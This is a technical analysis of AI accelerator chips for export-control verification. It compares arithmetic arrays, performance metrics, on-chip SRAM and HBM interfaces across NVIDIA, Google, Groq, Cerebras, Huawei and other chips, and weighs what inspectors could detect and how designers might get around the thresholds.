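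GPUs divide the work among many much smaller arrays, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. The first tensor cores, in the V100 of 2017, each multiplied a pair of 4 by 4 matrices per cycle, which takes 64 MACs. The H100 has four tensor cores in each of its 132 active compute blocks, for a total of 528. It needs roughly 270,000 MACs, or 512 per tensor core, to reach 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at its clock rate of about 1.83 GHz. The H100 therefore has about four times as many MACs as the first TPU, and they handle wider numbers, but each tensor core has less than a hundredth as many MACs as the TPU's grid.

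At low magnification, an H100 die shows 144 copies of a compute block, each containing registers, memory and scheduling circuits as well as tensor cores. NVIDIA's gaming GPUs have the same kind of repeated block.

Huawei's chips fall between the two designs. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, in Tom's Hardware, reports on die photographs that someone posting as Kurnalsalts labelled and published. The first Ascend 910 has 32 AI cores on a 456 mm² die. Its successor, the 910B, appears to have 25 on a 666 mm² die, and the 910C has two logic dies of that size.

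Ranking these chips by core count would give the wrong order. Huawei rated the 910 at 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second and rates the 910C at 800 trillion, or 400 trillion per die. If each 910C die also has 25 active cores, each core performs about twice as many operations per second as a core in the 910. Huawei's ratings suggest that heavily enhanced cores at least partly explain the larger die, although Tom's Hardware thought that explanation unlikely.

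### How much of the die is arithmetic

The matrix-multiply array takes up a quarter of the die in Google's first TPU, which is probably close to the high end for AI accelerators. NVIDIA does not publish a comparable figure for the H100, but the chip's transistor count allows a rough estimate.

The full H100 design has 80 billion transistors and 576 tensor cores, which together contain about 295,000 MACs. That is about 270,000 transistors for every MAC. A textbook multiplier for 16-bit floating-point numbers needs about 4,000 transistors. The accumulator, the circuits that line numbers up before an addition, and some registers might bring the total to 10,000 per MAC. On that basis, the matrix arithmetic accounts for about 4 per cent of the chip's transistors. Even if a MAC needs three times as many transistors as estimated, the share is only about 11 per cent.

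The rest of the chip stores data, moves it, schedules the work, or does other kinds of calculation. An inspector would have trouble finding a GPU's matrix-multiply circuits by eye because they occupy a small fraction of the die and are split into more than 500 separate pieces.

### Narrower numbers, smaller multipliers

The area of a MAC grows roughly with the square of the width of the numbers it handles. A binary multiplier works like long multiplication, forming a product for every pair of digits and then adding the products up. Multiplying two 4-bit whole numbers takes 16 digit products, two 8-bit numbers take 64, and two 16-bit numbers take 256.

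A floating-point number consists of a string of digits and a scale factor, as in scientific notation, and only the digits go through the multiplier. The standard 16-bit format has 11 significant binary digits, so multiplying two numbers takes 121 one-digit products. Google's 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps 8 digits and needs 64. Jouppi says this saved multiplier hardware and gave the same results as Google's existing software, which already shortened numbers in the same way to save storage.

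Digit products account for only part of a multiplier's area and energy. Jouppi and colleagues report that an 8-bit whole-number multiplication takes up to six times less area and energy than a standard 16-bit floating-point one, although it needs only half as many digit products. Much of the remaining difference comes from handling the scale factors. For additions, the difference is up to 38 times in area and 13 times in energy.

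A single multiplier circuit can also handle several number widths. The first TPU runs at half speed when either the weights or the inputs have 16 bits, and at quarter speed when both do. Cadence, a supplier of chip-design software, notes that MACs may be reconfigurable in this way. An inspector who counted physical multipliers would therefore need to know which widths they support to calculate the chip's throughput.

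Narrow number formats alone are a clue that a chip is built for AI. Neural networks tolerate 8-bit and even 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, whereas most scientific simulation needs 64 bits. A die with many thousands of 4-bit floating-point MACs therefore has few plausible uses other than AI. Identifying the format requires the layout file or a very detailed image.

### Turning arithmetic into a number

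The US export rules get round the question of layout by measuring output as total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. BIS defines the bit length as that of the wider of the two numbers going into the multiplication, so the width of the running total doesn't matter. This can decide a case. NVIDIA's RTX 4080 gaming card does about 320 trillion operations per second with 8-bit inputs and a 16-bit total, as Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Wafer Wars*, pointed out. Its TPP is 2,560 if 8 bits count and 5,120 if 16 do, and the main limit is 4,800.

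Officials add up the TPP of all the processing units on a chip, using the format that gives the highest total. For speed, they use the highest figure the manufacturer claims. They ignore gains from sparsity, which come from skipping multiplications by zero. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) warns that some companies advertise the sparse figure, though sparsity tends to make networks less accurate and takes extra work in training.

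NVIDIA, for example, advertises a sparse figure of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, so the dense figure is half that, 989.5 trillion. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832, slightly more exact than the rounded 15,840. *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023), an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, gives the same total.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area includes every logic die in the package made with non-planar transistors, which in practice means processes from about 16 nanometres onwards. Like the transistor count, it excludes memory dies and logic dies from older processes. The H100 has one 814 mm² logic die, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.45.

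The table applies both measures to the comparison chips. It uses Blackwell's B300 in place of Rubin, which has no published die area, and rounds the combined area of the B300's two dies to 1,600 mm². It omits the Tomahawk 6 because Broadcom publishes no multiply-accumulate rate for it. The EPYC row is for the 128-core version at its base clock.

| Chip | Peak dense rate (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density |
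|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B300 | 13,500 at 4 bits | 54,000 | about 34 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989.5 at 16 bits | 15,832 | 19.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 at 16 bits | 12,800 | about 9.6 |
| NVIDIA GB202, in the RTX 5090 gaming card | about 419 at 16 bits | about 6,700 | about 8.9 |
| Groq LPU, first generation | 750 at 8 bits | 6,000 | 8.3 |
| AMD EPYC 9005 | about 22 at 32 bits | about 700 | about 0.5 |
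| Apple A19 Pro, neural engine only | about 35 at 8 bits (assumed) | about 280 | about 2.8 |

Server and phone processors are far below the accelerators on both measures, but the gaming chip, GB202, is not. It has more arithmetic per square millimetre than Groq's accelerator and nearly as much as Huawei's.

### The limits in force

The current limits date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023), which introduced performance density and dropped an earlier limit on the speed of links between chips. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms that the November 2026 rule did not change the technical parameters.

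| Control level | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | from 2,400 to below 4,800 | from 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H100 exceeds both upper limits by a factor of about 3.3. The performance density limit is meant to cover smaller chips. Without it, a buyer could get the same computing power from more chips, each with a TPP under 4,800. Goujon and Kleinhans note that BIS set the density limit just below the 6.04 of NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor. Their table shows that the limit also covers Google's TPUv4, which has a TPP of 4,400 but a density of 7.81.

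The density limit also covered the L4, a small NVIDIA data-centre card. This surprised Patel and colleagues, who placed the card well below what even advocates of strict controls wanted to restrict.

Neither level applies to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker did not design or market it for data centres. Gaming cards above that figure, such as the RTX 5090, are controlled, but exporters may be able to use special licence exceptions. The numbers alone do not separate gaming chips from accelerators, and BIS relies on how the company presents the product.

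Two later rules also use TPP. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced its presumption of denial for certain exports to China with case-by-case review, provided that the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 would meet both conditions. The November 2026 rule limits the total TPP of data centres that provide remote computing to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight give the limit as 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s, and linked sites count as one data centre. Because this limit applies to the total, it makes no difference how a designer divides the arithmetic between chips.

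### What phones share with accelerators

Apple calls the matrix hardware in its phone processors the Neural Engine. It has not published the speed or area of the A19 Pro's Neural Engine, so the table above assumes 8-bit numbers and the 35 trillion operations per second that Apple gave for the 2023 A17 Pro. The resulting TPP of 280 is about 1/57 of the H100's. Dividing it by the area of the whole A19 Pro die, 99 mm², gives a density about a seventh of the H100's.

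The density gap narrows, and may reverse, if one counts only the area of the phone chip's Neural Engine. The Neural Engine would match the H100's density if it covered 14 mm², about a seventh of the phone chip. It is probably smaller, because the die also holds the main processor cores, the graphics cores, the camera circuits and several memory caches. If so, it does more arithmetic per square millimetre than the H100 as a whole. This comparison favours the phone, since the H100's area includes everything that feeds its tensor cores, but it means a magnified patch of a phone processor can look like a piece of an accelerator.

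Apple has also started putting matrix units in its graphics cores. tzakharko's *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5* describes one Apple graphics core as roughly comparable to a compute block in an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU. The A19 Pro has six such cores, while the H100 has 132 active compute blocks. BIS adds up all the units on a chip, so the phone's true TPP is higher than 280, but even four times that figure would be below 1,600, the lowest threshold in the rules.

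What distinguishes the phone, then, is the total amount of arithmetic on the die, and its small battery keeps that total low.

### Other chips with regular grids

Outside AI, signal processors have the hardware most similar to matrix-multiply arrays. They filter sound, images and radio signals by multiplying a run of samples by fixed coefficients and adding up the products, which is the operation a MAC performs. The equipment in a mobile-phone mast multiplies whole matrices to combine the signals from dozens of antennas. Field-programmable chips, whose logic customers configure after manufacture, often contain thousands of ready-made MACs for such jobs. BIS lists field-programmable chips among the kinds of chip that its limits can cover.

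Bitcoin mining chips also look regular because each has hundreds of identical cores, and they are often made on advanced processes because electricity is mining companies' main cost. Each core computes SHA-256, a hash function that scrambles data by adding 32-bit numbers and shifting and combining their bits. SHA-256 uses no multiplication, so the chip needs no multipliers and its TPP is close to zero.

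A cryptocurrency miner and an AI accelerator could both look like a field of repeated tiles in a low-resolution image. Examining the circuits in a tile or trying to run a neural network on the chip would easily distinguish them. Signal processors are harder to distinguish from accelerators because their multiply-accumulate units (MACs) could run a small network, though most have too few MACs to matter.

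### What scattering the multipliers would cost

*A Domain Specific Supercomputer for Training Deep Neural Networks*, Google's 2020 paper on its second and third TPUs, reports how splitting a grid into smaller ones affects speed and area. It compares one 256 by 256 grid with four of 128 by 128 and sixteen of 64 by 64, all with the same total number of MACs. The single large grid reached 22 to 30 per cent of its peak speed on real workloads, because many of the matrices were too small to fill it. The four 128 by 128 grids reached 37 to 48 per cent and took up about the same area as the large one.

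Using sixteen smaller grids raised this only slightly, to between 38 and 52 per cent, and needed more area. Inputs, outputs and control signals all pass through a grid's edges. A square grid with n cells on each side has n² MACs and 4n edge positions, or 4 ÷ n edge positions per MAC. This ratio is about 0.016 for the 256-wide grid and 0.25 for a 16-wide one. In Google's process, the multipliers determined the area of grids 128 or more cells wide, while the wires determined the area of grids 64 or fewer cells wide.

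NVIDIA accepts this lower density in every GPU it sells, in exchange for flexibility. The A100 and Google's TPUv4 use the same generation of manufacturing process, and the A100's performance density is 23 per cent lower in figures from Goujon and Kleinhans. (The TPUv4 figure implies a die of 563 mm², which matches an estimate by The Next Platform and may well come from it.) Part of the difference comes from the A100's circuits for 64-bit science and other work, so dividing the arithmetic into hundreds of small pieces probably lowers the chip's density by less than a quarter.

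Scattering a matrix-multiply array across a chip greatly reduces its efficiency only when the pieces are very small. Each core of the EPYC processor does 32 multiply-accumulates per cycle on 32-bit numbers, and its multipliers sit among the caches and control logic of a general-purpose processor. The package reaches about 0.5 TPP per square millimetre, around 40 times less than an H100 on a similar process. Matching one H100 would take about 22 packages. AMD did not design the EPYC for neural networks, and a designer trying to hide an accelerator could do better, but each step towards an ordinary processor layout loses some of the data reuse that makes the grid efficient.

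### Mixing in other blocks, or switching some off

A designer can also place AI cores next to unrelated circuits. The Kurnalsalts photographs include Huawei's Ascend 610, which has 16 general-purpose processor cores, eight large AI cores and some smaller ones. Tom's Hardware guesses that it is for devices outside data centres, which need both kinds of computing. If its large cores are as fast as those in the Ascend 910, they contribute a TPP of about 1,000, a quarter of the 910's. Such chips are ordinary products, so a mixture of blocks is not suspicious in itself. Adding unneeded circuits as camouflage is expensive, because a die that gives them half its area does half the AI work and costs about the same to make.

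A week after the October 2023 rule, Patel and colleagues predicted that NVIDIA could not design a new chip to get around it. They also said that filling a die with blank silicon would not help because the regulation accounts for it. The definition of applicable die area doesn't seem to support the second claim, because it includes all the area of a logic die, whether or not the designer uses it.

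NVIDIA's H20, announced for the Chinese market soon afterwards, also counts against the first. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368. It reportedly uses the same 814 mm² die as the H100 with most of the arithmetic units disabled, so its density is 2.9. Both figures are just under the limits in the table, 2,400 and 3.2. It takes nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100.

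An inspector in a fabrication plant would have trouble telling the H20 from the H100, because the H20 is restricted after lithography and its wafers would look the same. Counting the multipliers on a die gives the chip's maximum possible performance, while the data sheet gives the performance the manufacturer claims after disabling parts. A treaty would have to specify which of the two it limits, and whether the disabled parts must be impossible to turn back on. One advantage of counting multipliers is that a designer cannot leave them out without losing performance.

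Counting MACs could become harder if chips multiply numbers inside the memory cells, since such designs may have few conventional MACs. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese firms to invest heavily in these designs, but in 2023 saw no promise in them for the leading kinds of AI model. BIS already lists in-memory processors among the chips its rules cover, and a measure of output would still apply to them even if they had no identifiable multipliers.

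With conventional circuits, the hardware that supplies numbers to the multipliers is also difficult to conceal. If each of the H100's 270,000 MACs took two new 16-bit inputs every cycle, the chip would have to read about 2,000 trillion bytes per second, but its high-bandwidth memory delivers only about 3.35 trillion. The chip can keep its MACs busy only by storing numbers close to them and using each number many times. A design with scattered multipliers would need such storage next to every group of them.

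## On-chip memory

The storage beside the multipliers is almost always static random-access memory (SRAM). It uses the same type of transistor as the logic and is usually the easiest circuit to recognise in a photograph of a chip.

### From one bit to a smooth rectangle

An SRAM cell stores one bit with six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so the pair settles into one of two stable states and stays there while the power is on. The other two transistors connect the cell to the wires for reading and writing. DRAM, the memory in HBM stacks and desktop memory modules, needs only one transistor and a tiny capacitor per bit. It holds far more data in the same area, but it is slower, and the chip has to keep rewriting the data because the capacitor's charge leaks away.

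Foundry engineers design the SRAM cell once for each process and make it as small as they can. Chip designers then copy it thousands of times in rows and columns. Strips of circuits along the edges select a row and amplify its faint signal. Under a microscope, an SRAM block looks like a smooth rectangle with sharp edges, while other logic looks irregular and speckled because software places many different small circuits wherever they fit. An analyst can therefore usually outline a chip's memory without knowing what the chip does.

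### Why the multipliers need it close by

The H100's HBM supplies about a six-hundredth of the data that its multipliers could take in, so to keep them busy the chip has to use each number it fetches about 600 times. It can do this by working on square blocks of the matrices. Multiplying two n by n blocks requires fetching 2n² numbers and performing n³ multiplications, and uses each number n times. With n = 600, two blocks of 16-bit inputs take up 1.4 megabytes (MB), and the 32-bit running totals take up another 1.4 MB. In the ideal case, about 3 MB of on-chip memory would be enough.

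Real accelerators have far more than 3 MB of on-chip memory. The H100's multipliers are spread across more than 500 tensor cores, and a single 3 MB pool could not supply them all at once. Using each weight 600 times also requires processing hundreds of inputs together. A chip that answers a single user as fast as possible uses each weight only once per step, so its speed depends almost entirely on how fast it can read the weights.

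### Estimating area from capacity

Capacity and area are easy to convert into each other because every cell on a given process has the same size. On N3E, one of TSMC's 3-nanometre processes, the densest cell covers 0.021 µm², according to WikiChip's *IEDM 2022* (2022). The example below estimates the area that 500 MB, the capacity of Groq's current chip, the Groq 3, would take on N3E. Samsung makes the actual chip on a different process.

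- The cells alone need 500 million × 8 bits × 0.021 µm², or 84 mm².
- With supporting circuits, WikiChip estimates a density of 31.8 mebibits, or about 33 million bits, per square millimetre. This raises the area to 120 mm², of which the cells cover 70 per cent.
- Groq's first chip stores 137 bits for every 128 bits of data so that it can correct errors. The same allowance here gives about 128 mm².

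This is about 15 per cent of the reticle limit. It is a minimum, because a real design also needs wiring and test circuits, and fast memory consists of many small banks, each with its own edge circuits. These additions could plausibly increase the area by half, to about 190 mm².

An inspector who knows the manufacturing process can estimate how much memory a chip has by measuring the smooth rectangles in a die photograph.

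### A cell that has nearly stopped shrinking

The SRAM cell on N3E is the same size as on N5, TSMC's previous major process. The cell on N3B, a sister process, is only 5 per cent smaller than N5's. Logic shrank much more from N5 to N3, so memory now takes up a larger share of the same design's area. WikiChip gives the example of a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40 per cent of them in SRAM. The memory covers 17.6 per cent of the die on a 16-nanometre process, 22.5 per cent on N5 and nearly 30 per cent on N3. A treaty that defined AI chips by the share of area in SRAM would need frequent revision for this reason alone.

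TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2, increases SRAM density, apparently without shrinking the memory cell. LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, reports from a TSMC conference paper that the cell is still 0.021 µm². TSMC reached 38.1 megabits per square millimetre by shrinking the supporting circuits, since its new transistors allow 512 cells on one wire instead of 256. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* had earlier listed a cell of 0.0175 µm² at almost the same density. That figure was probably an estimate, because it is the size one gets by assuming that the supporting circuits take the same share of the area as before.

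Cerebras's wafer-sized processors all have the same area, so they show the effect in real products. AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* gives 18 gigabytes (GB) of SRAM for the first version, on a 16-nanometre process, and 40 GB for the second, on 7 nanometres. The third, on a 5-nanometre process, has 44 GB, which is only 10 per cent more than the second, although it has 54 per cent more transistors. The 5-nanometre memory cell is somewhat smaller than the 7-nanometre one, so the small rise in memory is partly a design choice.

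### How much memory each chip has

The table covers four of the eight comparison chips and adds two accelerators with unusually large memories. For the H100, GB202 and EPYC, it counts only the largest shared cache (memory that holds copies of recently used data). The transistor share is based on an assumed six transistors per bit and excludes error-correcting bits. SRAM's share of the die area is usually smaller than its share of transistors, as in WikiChip's example.

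| Chip | On-chip SRAM | Share of transistors | SRAM per multiply-accumulate unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 50 MB | 3% | about 190 bytes |
| Groq LPU, first generation | 231 MB | 41% | about 560 bytes |
| Google TPUv4i | 144 MB | 45% | about 2,300 bytes |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44,000 MB | 53% | about 12,000 bytes (previous version) |
| NVIDIA GB202, in the RTX 5090 | 96 MB | 5% | about 1,200 bytes |
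| AMD EPYC 9005, 128 cores | 512 MB | 18% | about 130,000 bytes |

No threshold for total SRAM separates the accelerators from the other chips. The EPYC server processor has more than twice as much SRAM as Groq's first chip and ten times as much as the H100. A phone processor has a few tens of megabytes, not much less than the H100.

The amount of on-chip memory also varies widely among accelerators. Jouppi (2021) compares two chips built only to run trained models. Google's TPUv4i has 144 MB on a die of less than 400 mm², and NVIDIA's T4 has 18 MB on a die of 545 mm².

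Published capacities can also leave out part of the memory. Wccftech's *Cerebras Intros 3rd Gen Wafer-Scale Chip For AI* credits the WSE-3 with 880 times the on-chip memory of an H100, but counts only the H100's shared cache. Including the registers and small memories inside the H100's compute blocks adds about 66 MB, which lowers the ratio to below 400 and raises the share of the H100's transistors used for on-chip memory to about 7 per cent.

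Huawei's Ascend 910C is missing from the table because the only SRAM figure for it is doubtful. A news report that KevinK reposted in the forum thread *TechInsights Teardown* gives the chip 84 MB of SRAM, 32 cores and 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The last two numbers belong to the original Ascend 910, so the 84 MB probably does too.

### Accelerators that run from SRAM alone

Groq's first LPU keeps a model's weights entirely in SRAM. *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) describes a die with four grids of 320 by 320 MACs and 88 strips of memory, 44 on each side of the chip. The memory can load all four grids with new weights, 409,600 in total, in less than 40 clock cycles. The chip has no caches. Software decides in advance where every number will be at every cycle, so the chip never stalls on a cache miss.

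Groq never sold its second-generation chip. According to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, that chip's links to others could not reach their advertised speed. NVIDIA then paid $20 billion to license Groq's designs and hire most of its staff, and now sells the third generation as the Groq 3. StorageReview reports that the Groq 3 racks are in full production.

The Groq 3 has 500 MB of SRAM, which it can read at 150 trillion bytes per second. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data Center Racks* lists 288 GB of HBM at 22 trillion bytes per second for NVIDIA's Rubin GPU. A Groq 3 could read its whole memory 300,000 times a second and a Rubin about 76 times, but the Rubin's memory is 576 times as large.

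A model with 70 billion one-byte weights fits on one Rubin, which takes 3.2 milliseconds to read all the weights and so can run at most about 310 steps a second for one user. The same model needs 140 Groq 3 chips. If they work one after another, each on its own layers, reading the weights takes 0.47 milliseconds, which allows about 2,100 steps a second. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs four Rubins or 2,000 Groq 3 chips (about eight racks of 256).

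On an SRAM-only chip, the weights also leave little room for the growing record of each conversation that a language model has to store. NVIDIA therefore pairs the Groq racks with Rubin GPUs. The GPUs handle the part of each step that consults the record, and the Groq chips handle layers that depend only on the weights and the current input. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) notes that total output per watt falls as more of the work moves to the Groq chips. Patel and colleagues consider a Groq system on its own uneconomic for serving many users, although customers may pay a premium for its speed.

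This weakens SRAM-only chips as a substitute for GPUs, but they still matter to an inspector. The Groq 3 does 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance of 9,600, twice the main US export limit. It has no HBM and, as a single die, needs no advanced packaging, so a check for either would miss it. It is easier to identify by its size. The die is close to the reticle limit, and its 500 MB of SRAM alone takes 24 billion transistors. The first LPU stayed under the foundry rule's 30-billion-transistor threshold only because Groq used an old process.

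Cerebras takes the same approach with a whole wafer. According to Tom's Hardware, its main product in 2025, the WSE-3, has 900,000 cores and 44 GB of SRAM, with up to 1.2 million GB of external memory for models that do not fit in SRAM. The WSE-3 Turbo, announced in 2026, has the same area, transistor count and number of cores (Cerebras, *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale*) but twice the clock speed (ServeTheHome, *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). Memory bandwidth rose to 43,000 trillion bytes per second, about 2,000 times Rubin's.

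The comparison with Rubin is between a whole wafer and a package with two compute dies. Per square millimetre of compute silicon, the wafer's advantage is still about 70 times. SemiAnalysis attributes the added bandwidth to higher power and expects at best a slight improvement in performance per watt, whereas Cerebras claims ten times as many tokens per watt.

Both product lines will probably depend less on SRAM within a few years. Patel and colleagues expect a later Groq chip, the LP40, to have DRAM bonded directly on top of the logic. Cerebras plans the same for its CS-6 system, apparently with less SRAM on the wafer to make room for more arithmetic circuits. An inspector who recognises these chips by their huge SRAM would then need to look for other features, even though neither company is making the change to hide anything.

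### Servers, switches and stacked caches

Server processors have large caches because ordinary programs access memory unpredictably, and fetching data from main memory is slow. Each compute die in an EPYC 9005 has a 32 MB cache that its cores share. AMD also sells versions of some server processors with an extra 64 MB cache die bonded on top of each compute die, a technique it introduced in 2022. The largest previous-generation EPYC with these extra dies, the 9684X, has 1,152 MB of shared cache in total, more than twice the on-chip memory of a Groq 3.

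Switch chips need SRAM to hold packets of data that are waiting for a busy port. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 has a buffer of about 165 MB, which is more SRAM than the TPUv4i has. A test that flagged every chip with more than 100 MB would therefore flag ordinary server and network chips but miss the H100, which has a 50 MB shared cache.

Stacking makes the total even less reliable, because it can move memory off the logic die. AMD's MI300X, an AI accelerator from 2023, keeps 256 MB of cache in the dies underneath its compute dies. SRAM gains little from the newest process, so it makes sense to build it on an older, cheaper one and save the expensive silicon for logic. An inspector who saw only the compute wafers would miss this cache. An agreement that leaves memory dies out of its transistor count, as the US foundry rule does, would also have to specify whether a die that is almost all SRAM counts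 as a memory die.

### Where the memory sits

The arrangement of the SRAM distinguishes accelerators better than the amount. In an EPYC compute die, one large pool serves a small group of cores. In an accelerator, the memory is split into many pieces spread among the arithmetic units. The H100 has small memories in every compute block. A Graphcore chip has more than 1,200 cores, each with its own 256 kilobytes. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* explains that each 16-bit MAC in Cerebras's WSE-2 can reach 12 kilobytes at full speed.

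Groq's design lies between these patterns. All units share a single pool of memory, according to WikiChip's *Groq Tensor Streaming Processor Delivers 1 PetaOPS of Compute*, but that memory is physically divided into vertical strips next to the matrix units. xpu.pub describes the same strips in the Groq 3.

Designers can't easily give up distributed memory, because its bandwidth comes from reading many banks at once. Groq's first chip has 176 memory banks that each deliver 320 bytes per cycle, or about 55 trillion bytes per second in total at 1 GHz. A single bank of the same width holding all the cells would deliver 0.32 trillion bytes per second, a tenth of what the H100 gets from its HBM. Separate banks gathered in one corner of the die could still supply the same total bandwidth, but the wires from there to the multipliers would take up area and power. The large shared cache can move to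 another die with a modest penalty, but the small memories that feed the multipliers directly are much harder to move.

These small blocks also help an inspector find the arithmetic units. A GPU's multipliers are hard to pick out by eye, but the smooth rectangles beside them are easy to see, and hundreds of identical groups of rectangles indicate a highly parallel processor. This pattern rules out server processors. It also rules out Bitcoin miners, whose cores need almost no memory, but not gaming GPUs such as GB202.

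## Interfaces to high-bandwidth memory

When a model's weights do not fit in on-chip memory, the chip can work only as fast as the DRAM outside the logic die supplies them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fastest kind of DRAM in mass production, and SemiAnalysis reports that all the leading accelerators for training and running generative models use it.

### How a stack delivers its data

An HBM stack is a pile of DRAM dies, usually 8 or 12, on a base die that passes data between them and the processor. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias run through every die, so data takes a short vertical path instead of travelling around the edges.

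HBM gets its speed from a very wide connection. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data lines, which Siemens (2026), a supplier of chip-design software, describes as 16 independent channels. HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048. In the original HBM3 standard each line carries up to 6.4 gigabits per second (Gb/s), so one stack delivers

1,024 lines × 6.4 Gb/s ÷ 8 bits per byte = 819 GB/s.

AnandTech's *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory* gives 9.2 Gb/s per line, which by the same calculation comes to about 1,180 GB/s per stack. For HBM4, Micron advertises more than 11 Gb/s per line, or over 2,800 GB/s per stack. The H100's five active stacks supply 3,350 GB/s in total, or about 5.2 Gb/s per line, which is below the HBM3 maximum.

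Graphics memory (GDDR) uses fewer and faster data lines than HBM. It sits in separate packages on the circuit board, and Micron wrote in a paper on the older HBM2E that board wiring limited a processor to about 384 data lines. The only way to get more bandwidth was to speed up each line. NVIDIA has since reached 512 lines in the RTX 5090 gaming card, each running at 28 Gb/s, for 1,792 GB/s in total. That is a little more than two HBM3 stacks can deliver at full speed.

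A thousand lines per stack are too many for the plastic-like base of an ordinary chip package. According to the engineering site Wevolver, the wires there would be too long and would delay, weaken and mix the signals. Chip makers therefore use a silicon interposer, which has much finer wiring. Some newer packages replace the full interposer with small silicon bridges under the gaps between dies.

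The dies connect to the interposer through microbumps, dots of solder roughly 50 micrometres apart. The bumps that join a die directly to an ordinary package are usually around 130 micrometres apart, so microbumps fit about seven times as many connections into the same area.

### What shows on the logic die, and when

For each memory stack, the logic die needs a circuit block called a PHY, which sends and receives the electrical signals. Designers put PHYs at the edge of the die, next to the stacks, to keep the wires short. Each PHY contains a strip of circuits for every channel, so it looks like a long block with a repeating pattern.

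The size of the stacks limits how many a die can have. A stack is about 11 mm wide and the longest side of a die that fits in one lithography exposure is 33 mm, so three stacks fit along each long side, for a total of six, as in the H100. To attach more, a designer has to add dies, as NVIDIA did in Blackwell, which has eight stacks.

Gaming GPUs also have PHYs along their edges, for GDDR memory, and these could look similar to HBM PHYs in a blurred image. The bumps are a better guide, because a die that connects to GDDR through a circuit board does not need microbumps. However, a die with microbumps does not necessarily use HBM, because designers also use microbumps to join logic dies.

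| Production stage | What is there to see |
|---|---|
| Design file, held by the foundry | PHY blocks and planned bump positions |
| Logic wafer during fabrication | PHY circuits, until metal layers cover them |
| Logic wafer after bumping, at the foundry or a packaging company | Fields of microbumps |
| Memory wafer, at a memory maker | Through-silicon vias |
| Package assembly | HBM stacks beside the logic die |

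The memory stacks are added only at the last stage. Micron ships HBM2E as a finished, tested stack, and the customer's packaging company joins it to the logic die. A foundry could therefore see the PHYs without knowing which memory, if any, the customer will attach. It can establish an upper limit on the HBM, since a die made without an HBM connection can't gain one later. The H100's unused sixth stack shows that the number of PHYs may overstate the memory in the product.

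### Memory across the comparison chips

The table adds Blackwell's B300 and the two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 to the usual eight chips. The figures for Huawei's chips, the B300 and Rubin's bandwidth come from Epoch AI. The rest are makers' specifications, except the A19 Pro's, which is inferred from its reported memory type. The last column divides bandwidth by total processing performance (TPP).

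| Chip | Main memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | GB/s per unit of TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | HBM4 | 22,000 | not calculated |
| NVIDIA B300 | HBM3E | 8,000 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | HBM | 4,000 | 0.50 |
| NVIDIA H100 | HBM3 | 3,350 | 0.21 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | HBM2E | 3,200 | 0.25 |
| NVIDIA GB202, in the RTX 5090 | GDDR7 | 1,792 | 0.27 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | probably phone-type memory | 1,600 | 0.20 |
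| AMD EPYC 9005 | DDR5 | about 600 | about 0.9 |
| Apple A19 Pro | LPDDR5X | about 77 | about 0.3 (neural engine only) |
| Groq LPU, first generation | none, on-chip SRAM only | none | none |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | none, on-chip buffer only | none | none |

Every chip with more than 2,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth is an accelerator with HBM. Below that, accelerators and other chips overlap, because a gaming chip has more bandwidth than one of Huawei's current accelerators. The ratio in the last column doesn't distinguish AI chips, because gaming chips and phones also have little memory bandwidth for their computing power.

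### Other chips that use HBM

HBM also suits some jobs outside AI that move a lot of data.

- **Programmable logic.** AMD's field-programmable Versal HBM chips have up to 32 GB of HBM2E at about 820 GB/s. Buyers use them in network and test equipment.
- **Supercomputer processors.** Fujitsu's A64FX, the processor in Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, has 32 GB of HBM2 at 1,024 GB/s.
- **Router chips.** Broadcom's Jericho2 uses HBM to store packets of data during congestion. The Tomahawk line, made for the shorter links inside data centres, manages with a buffer on the die.

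AMD also sold gaming cards with HBM, from 2015 to the Radeon VII of 2019, before going back to GDDR for that market. Cost is one likely reason, as SemiAnalysis puts the price of HBM per gigabyte at three or more times that of ordinary DDR5.

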